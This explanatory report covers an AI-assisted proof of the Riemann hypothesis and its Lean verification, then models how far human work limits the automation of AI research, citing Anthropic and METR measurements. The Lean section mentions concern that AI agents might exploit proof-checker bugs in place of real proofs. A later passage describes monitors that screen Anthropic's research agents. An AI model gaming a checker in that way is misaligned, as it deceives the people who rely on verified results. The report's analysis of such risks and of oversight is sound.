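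People had already done some of the work. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

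OpenAI followed in October with 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros except an easily described set lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie less than 1/2 from the line. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already shown that they lie at most 3/8 from it.

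On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether AI was still several years from proving it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He calls the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

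Alpöge did not claim to understand everything he was publishing. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. On the day Alpöge published, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof that takes a different route. He had been writing it without AI for almost 12 years.

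This is strong evidence that an inventor no longer has to carry the whole burden of knowledge, at least in mathematics. Human expertise still played a part. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude left him behind, and in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Steven Strogatz of Cornell compares him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. We can't tell from one case how well Claude would have done alone.

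### How a computer checks a proof

Checking proofs used to be much slower. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

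In Lean, this kind of checking is routine. A proof in Lean is a program, and a small component called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel does only this, so a person can trust the outcome without having followed the argument.

Lean itself had bugs in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding flaws in proof checkers, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. His remedy was a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Users can also run several independently written checkers on the same proof, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug.

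On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) under the name of his blog, Xena. Its four tests for judging such proofs amount to asking whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid or relies on a flaw in Lean.

All four came out well for the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement, certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers ran several checkers, including Lean's own kernel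 and con-leche, on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he confirmed all 175,187 modules of the code and found that its five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO adds that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. Sutherland's record also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions, which remain open.

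On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, both written by Claude. The original had 17.4 million lines. The version meant to be readable has about 300,000, and the compact one has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day, and *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the new versions, reports favourable results from Sutherland too.

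According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools the argument needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers had tried deleting unused code, but they removed only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer.

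The computer check of the Kepler conjecture was finished sixteen years after the proof was announced, compared with one day for the Riemann hypothesis. Formal checking has therefore almost removed human understanding as a limit on confirming new mathematics, if the author supplies complete code.

OpenAI's results have had less scrutiny. Its Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean version, and Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof wrote in October that there seemed to be little doubt about its correctness, though they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. In his post, Buzzard counts 290 manuscripts with Lean code out of 722, which is 40%, but he also gives the share as around 45%. OpenAI has retracted three manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error. In about 38 of the 290 that have it, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims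 to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures among the rest, but as of mid-November many of them had not been through all his tests.

### What the check leaves to people

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice the error only when they tried to prove the statement, and they might never notice a mistake that way if it made a statement too easy to prove.

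The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case. Its formal statement takes one line, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

Other theorems are much harder to state. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. AxiomMath has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right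 was that AxiomMath's code had proved it. People still need to understand such statements, but these run to thousands of lines rather than millions.

People also want to know why a theorem is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the Riemann proof doesn't answer that question at all, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called what Alpöge had released "garbled". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports both reactions and a complaint from Brian Conrad of Stanford that publishing a proof without fully understanding it was "completely outrageous". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet.

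The shorter versions haven't changed that. When Sernau released them, no mathematician had read the whole proof, and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November his draft ran to 265 pages, but several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could easily follow. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

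How much this delay matters depends on how the proof is used. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the new proof. But to adapt its method to another problem, a person, or perhaps an AI system, must understand it. Avigad and colleagues warn that formal code nobody uses is worth little, and that millions of lines of it could crowd out better work. They contrast it with two earlier AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, which mathematicians understood and built on.

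So the lack of human understanding has mostly delayed the effects of these proofs on mathematics, while the ability to produce them has kept growing. That growth would slow too if people had to understand each result before an AI system could build on it, but Lean doesn't require this. People still choose most of the questions, and a proof checker's kernel can't check whether a question is worth asking.

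Few other fields can check results this way. Mathematics has exact statements and a finite list of axioms, but nobody can write a formal proof that a drug is safe or that a bridge is worth building. Some computing problems come closer, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but companies still have people review AI-written code. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding. The comprehension limit may therefore disappear in some fields but remain in others.

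### Whether human concepts set a ceiling

AI systems learn largely from what people have written, so human comprehension may limit them in another way. *From AGI to ASI* discusses the hypothesis that AI trained on human work faces an "abstraction barrier" and cannot go beyond human concepts. Such a system could combine existing ideas far faster than any person, but stall wherever the next step needed an idea nobody had had. Progress would then depend on people to supply new concepts.

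The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test. In March 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields medallist, said mathematicians valued such problems because solving them probably needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. AI could make a new connection without crossing the barrier, so creating a new type of mathematics would be much stronger evidence against the barrier.

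*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which mostly describes a new connection. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials behave rather like whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is easy to measure for polynomials because one can differentiate them, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

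Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and this led him and Claude to theta lifts, an existing technique for carrying a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift could imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested chaining √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected the chaining to astonish other mathematicians, even though Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both human inventions.

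Anthropic's earlier work on the zeta function fits the same pattern. The result was a by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic presented it as evidence that AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways. The barrier hypothesis allows for AI to extend ideas in this way.

There are also reasons to doubt the barrier. Human mathematicians learn from earlier human work too, and some still invent new concepts, so learning from people can't be an obstacle in itself. Anyone using Lean can define a new object in terms of old ones, and the kernel will check proofs about it just as it does for familiar ones. An AI system that trains on problems with checkable answers can be rewarded for an approach that appears in no textbook. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that systems could train on data they generate by acting in simulations and in the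 real world.

Even a real barrier could be a long way off. If the Riemann proof contains only combinations of known ideas, then known ideas were enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and nobody knows how many other problems they could solve. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect the proof to contain new ideas, but it will be hard to judge whether any of them amounts to a new concept until Rubinstein or someone else has finished explaining the proof.

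## How far slow human work can hold back fast machines

Even an AI system that surpasses human understanding may have to wait for people to choose its problems, read its results and approve the next step. Whether this waiting slows growth in a capability depends on how much research that growth requires and how much of the research people must do themselves.

### The staff behind Moore's law

By the 2010s, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Eighteen is a little over four doublings, so the number of researchers doubled roughly once a decade while density doubled every two years. The paper also finds that research effort rose in other industries, products and firms while the percentage improvement per researcher shrank. The burden of knowledge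 may be one reason.

"Researchers" is a loose term here. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the study measured research spending, which covers equipment as well as people.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. Even if that takes 25 times as many researchers, each of them achieves vastly more than before in absolute terms. This is true, but forecasters extend curves of percentage growth, and sustaining that growth now takes more researchers.

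### When the staff stops growing

Economists often describe this with a simple growth law. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of components on a chip, and R the research effort going into it. Then:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Every doubling of A takes the same amount of work if β is 0, and twice as much as the one before if β is 1.

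Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = δ R^λ / A^β. For g to stay constant, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. So whenever β is above 0, steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing research effort. The chip figures fit λ = 1 and β = 0.2, because the staff grew about a fifth as fast as density.

With a fixed workforce, R stays constant and the solution is:

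A(t) = A₀ (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

A₀ and g₀ are the level and the growth rate when the staff stops growing. On a logarithmic chart, the curve keeps flattening but never reaches a ceiling, so it is neither an exponential nor an S-curve.

How sharply the curve bends depends on the technology. The table compares chips with AI algorithms. It uses the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate and a β of about 1, close to the value Chan and colleagues use for AI research.

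| Years after the staff stops growing | Chips, old curve | Chips, fixed staff | AI algorithms, old curve | AI algorithms, fixed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7-fold | 4.4-fold | 243-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 10 | 32-fold | 14-fold | 59,000-fold | 12-fold |
| 20 | 1,024-fold | 77-fold | 3.5 billion-fold | 23-fold |

If people have to do all the research and their number stops rising, chips would still complete more than six of their ten doublings over twenty years, while AI algorithms would complete only four or five of their 32. The steepest curves would bend within a year or two, so the objection from human limits would be correct about them.

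### Machines as researchers

The oldest reply is that people don't have to do the research. The British statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than they can, and those could design better ones still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens with this passage from Good. Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", saying that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress and create still greater intelligence on ever shorter timescales. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

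Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with numbers in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then equally capable AI systems take over the work. After two years the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years.

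Yudkowsky's argument makes the same hyperbolic assumption as von Foerster's population formula, and it leaves out β, though each doubling should take more work than the last. But adding β makes little difference if computers improve as chips have. With a β of 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more work than the one before, but the researchers are twice as fast, so it takes 57% as long. All the doublings together then take 4.7 years instead of four. So the objection that ideas get harder to find is not enough to refute Yudkowsky. His other assumption, that machines do all of the work, is easier to challenge.

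There could certainly be enough AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models write) a day. In one test of AI research skill, a model used about half a million tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands. The comparison assumes that expert-level AI systems will need no more computing power to run than those of 2026, and it doesn't show that so many researchers could all find enough useful work at once.

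People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers count any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or no human involvement. They recommend measuring the strength of the feedback instead.

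### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose machines do all the research, and a technology twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. R is then proportional to A, and the growth law becomes:

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now c A^(λ−β), where c is another constant. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, r, determines how this rate changes as A rises. It is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when all the research done so far doubles. If r is 1, doubling the research makes AI systems twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, which is enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually slows down if r is below 1.

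Chan and colleagues, more than twenty researchers including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, take their values of r from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below the threshold in two of the three areas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

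Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, using averages from Ho and Whitfill's study. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times its original speed after about 17 months, so a year of progress at the old pace takes five weeks. If the series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two more months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that, because r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and some problems have to be solved one after another however many researchers there are.

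The threshold matters less for extending the curves into the 2030s than for an explosion. The table shows how long software would take to improve roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. β is 1 in every row except the last, which uses the two averages above.

| Who does the research | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| A fixed human staff | 384 years |
| AI systems, r = 0.83 | 6.7 years |
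| AI systems, r = 1 | 3.8 years |
| AI systems, r = 1.4 | 1.5 years |

Even with the chess estimate, growth would slow only gently, and the curve would still look steep in the early 2030s. The first two rows differ from each other far more than the others do. Whether the curve continues therefore depends more on whether machines can do all the research than on whether r is slightly above or below 1.

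The estimates of r could still be too high. They are based on a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from, or depended on, larger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps far more at large scale than at small scale. The estimates also measure how efficiently people can train a model, but the number of artificial researchers depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run.

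Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat more capable AI systems as if they were merely more numerous, even though a thousand mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which could bias r in either direction. Nobody has tested these growth laws at speeds close to those they predict.

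Even in a laboratory with no people, there would be a limit on how quickly one AI generation could produce the next. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the time between generations could not shrink any further.

### A tenth of the work

All these calculations assume full automation. Critics can accept Good's argument about capable machines and still object that people will keep doing some of the steps. A company may want a person to choose the research direction, judge an ambiguous result or decide whether a new model is safe enough to use.

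In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument about computers that applies here too. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and machines take over 90 of them. Let α be the automated share, here 0.9, and let the machines be s times as fast as people. As a fraction of the original time, the project now takes (1 − α) + α/s, so the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

Machines ten times as fast as people make the project 5.3 times as fast. Machines a hundred times as fast make it 9.2 times as fast, and machines a thousand times as fast make it 9.9 times as fast. As s grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − α), which is ten, because the ten human hours still take ten hours.

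Amdahl's law assumes that machine work can't reduce the human part, but often it can. An AI system that tests a thousand ideas and throws out the bad ones leaves a scientist with fewer to judge. Economists measure how well one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the tasks must come in fixed proportions, like one signature for every experiment. As σ rises toward 1, extra work of one kind can make up for more of a shortage of another.

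Tadepalli uses σ to calculate how much research a fixed human staff can support. His model treats research as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. If y(i) is the amount of work done on task i, total research output is:

R = ( ∫₀¹ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

For σ between 0 and 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. Now let machines do an unlimited amount of work on the automated share α. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so those tasks drop out of the integral. The human staff L spreads itself over the remaining share, 1 − α, and each of those tasks gets L/(1 − α). That leaves:

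R = ( (1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

The two outer exponents cancel on the second factor, leaving (1 − α)^(σ/(σ−1)) × L/(1 − α). Combining the powers of 1 − α gives the ceiling:

R = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ = 0, this is L/(1 − α), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the staff could do without machines. Its last column uses Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61.

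| Automated share α | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

AI systems led 26% of research work at Anthropic in August 2026. If that figure corresponds to α, the maximum speed-up would be only 1.4 to 2.2 times. Most of the gain comes when nearly all the work is automated, which helps explain why a laboratory could automate much of its work and notice only a modest speed-up.

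These figures are ceilings that could be reached only with unlimited machine labour, which nobody has. If α is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and machines supply 100 times as much labour as the human staff, research output rises 55-fold. With 1,000 times as much, it rises 92-fold, close to the ceiling of 100.

The ceiling may also be too high, because it assumes that everyone whose job a machine takes over can move to the remaining human tasks and do them equally well. But a good programmer isn't necessarily a good judge of research directions. If nobody can move, the ceiling for 99% automation falls from 10,000 to 100 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0 it falls to 1, meaning no speed-up, because the people already doing the remaining tasks can do no more of them than before.

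Nobody knows the right σ for AI research either. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and he allows anything from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on evidence about how businesses replace workers with equipment. At 99% automation, increasing σ from 0 to 0.61 raises the ceiling by a factor of more than a thousand, so people who disagree about whether humans will be a serious bottleneck may just be assuming different values of σ.

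### Weak links in the economy

The same mathematics is behind a wider argument about economic growth, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied to AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that as other things get cheaper, the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost. His standard example is a string quartet, which takes as many musician-hours to perform as it did two centuries ago. Economic growth then depends more and more on the slow tasks, however fast the rest improves. Tadepalli interprets their paper to mean that explosive growth depends on full automation.

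Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these slow tasks weak links, and they tested the idea against US history in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). For any given task, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. In their account, automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk about the work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

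Such gains can be large without producing an explosion, because the tasks still left to people hold back the total. Jones illustrates this with software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. He says an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2% richer. The formula gives the same answer at σ = 0.5 if software is 2% of the value of all tasks and people cannot move between tasks. This example does not apply to AI in general, because AI can take over tasks that nobody counts as software today. Jones gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), where a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

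The forecasts from the model depend heavily on how quickly that happens. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then. The disagreement is more about how long weak links last than whether they exist.

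Jones and Tonetti also have to assume which tasks machines will take next. In their model these are, on average, the tasks with the highest labour costs, where people are least productive. This seems reasonable for a factory buying robots, but less obviously so for an AI company, whose systems may learn whichever tasks are easiest to check, even if their labour costs were never high.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and the extra output pays for more research. But the main version of the model sets σ to 1, which rules out a bottleneck from tasks that only people can do, as World Commerce Review's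 *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains. In the formula for the ceiling, the exponent becomes infinite at σ = 1, so the ceiling disappears as soon as machines do any of the work.

The results of both simulations therefore depend heavily on the choice of σ. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter in the real economy but find that fast enough automation can overcome them. This finding is a better reply to Jones and Tonetti than the six-year figure because it doesn't require σ to be 1.

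All of these forecasts are about the whole economy, but weak links slow the growth of AI capabilities only if they are in the research that produces the models.

### When the human share shrinks

A ceiling is fixed only if the automated share of tasks is fixed. Suppose people do half of the tasks this year, a quarter next year and an eighth the year after. At σ = 0 the ceiling doubles each year, and at σ = 0.5 it quadruples. If the halving continues, research can keep growing exponentially without full automation, even though people remain the bottleneck throughout.

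What matters is whether the ceiling rises as fast as the research effort that the curve needs. For a human share shrinking at a steady rate, the growth rate of the ceiling is that rate divided by 1 − σ. Tadepalli tests whether this could be fast enough to sustain an acceleration with a fixed human staff and fixed computing power. For each doubling of research, two things have to at least double:

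- the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks
- the supply of machine labour, which with a fixed number of chips means making AI systems cheaper to run

The second condition matters because taking on more tasks doesn't create more artificial researchers. It only spreads the existing ones more thinly.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking by combining METR's time horizons with how long people took to do 96 METR tasks. Tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer, and from this pattern he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still done by people. He uses METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days and attributes 46% of the growth to better software rather than more computing power. Over the same period, research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

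He estimates that each doubling of research doubles the ceiling about 3.45 times (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the supply of machine labour 1.07 times (0.45 to 2.52). Both figures exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this isn't the probability of an explosion. In 80% of the simulations, the cost of running AI systems is a tighter limit than the human share.

If we set σ to 0 and keep Tadepalli's other baseline numbers, the ceiling result still holds, with the ceiling doubling about 1.35 times for each doubling of research. The result fails if long tasks are also much more common than he assumes. With σ still at 0 and the lowest value in his range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, the ceiling doubles only about 0.54 times for each doubling of research. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest if AI research contains many very long tasks and machine work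 cannot make up for a lack of human work on them.

METR's tasks may not represent the human part of the work well, since each has a result that somebody can grade. Deciding whether a line of research is worth another year isn't obviously just a longer version of debugging a program. If some tasks resist automation for reasons unrelated to length, the human share will fall quickly at first and then stop falling.

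Another METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, used a model with only eight parameters to forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Tadepalli's rate, which is faster at least on paper, would cut the human share of the work from half to 1% in about nineteen months. It would still be unclear what happens to the last 1%.

### A share that never disappears

If people always had to do some share of the research, progress that depends on exponentially growing research would eventually slow. The table shows how soon this would happen if the human staff stayed fixed, started with no AI help, and then got enough machine labour to reach the ceiling. For AI, it assumes that research effort must keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the staff had been growing. For chips, it assumes that research effort must double every decade.

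| Permanent human share | σ | Ceiling | AI reaches it after | Chips reach it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 2.7 years | 33 years |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 5.4 years | 66 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 11 years | 133 years |
| 1% | 0.61 | 134,000 | 14 years | 170 years |

Counting from the end of 2026, a permanent human share of 1% could bend the AI curve in the early 2030s or not until about 2040, depending on σ. A growing staff would delay this. Even a permanent share of 10% would hardly affect the chip curve before 2060. Slow human work is therefore a serious objection to extending the steepest AI curves through the 2040s, but a weak one to extending the older chip-density curve.

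A sceptic needs to show that the human share will stop shrinking, or shrink too slowly, and that machines cannot easily compensate. Someone who expects the curve to continue needs to show that the human share will keep shrinking fast enough and that the supply of machine labour will grow, whether from more chips or from cheaper AI. Neither side has the evidence yet. Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain link is how much better AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including that AI systems may be good at research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

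Computing power for experiments may limit research before people do. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

A human share could also remain because people want it to. If a company requires a staff member to approve every new training run, machine work cannot replace that approval, so σ for that step is 0. Better AI systems could prepare the decision and shorten the reading, but the person would still limit how fast the approval could be given. Unlike a limit set by a task that machines cannot do, this one would last only as long as the company kept the rule.

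## What AI laboratories show about the human share of research

If the objection is right about how much people limit the pace of research, AI companies should have trouble speeding up, however much of the work they automate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both automated a good deal of it, and in November 2026 METR published a measurement of what happened to Anthropic's research pace.

### How much of the work machines do

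Anthropic rates AI's role in its research and development from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which the company calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic admits that the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

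Automated systems now do much of the supervision too. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for staff to read. One monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The human share of supervision can evidently become very small if the company trusts its monitors.

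OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed on selected research tasks, while Anthropic reports a share of all the work. Neither company's figures show whether using AI in research is making its models improve faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

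The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. METR, judging slightly more broadly, estimates that the models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

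Outsiders could easily have missed the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models. A handful of recent models therefore noticeably affect the result.

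METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the share were exactly 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together.

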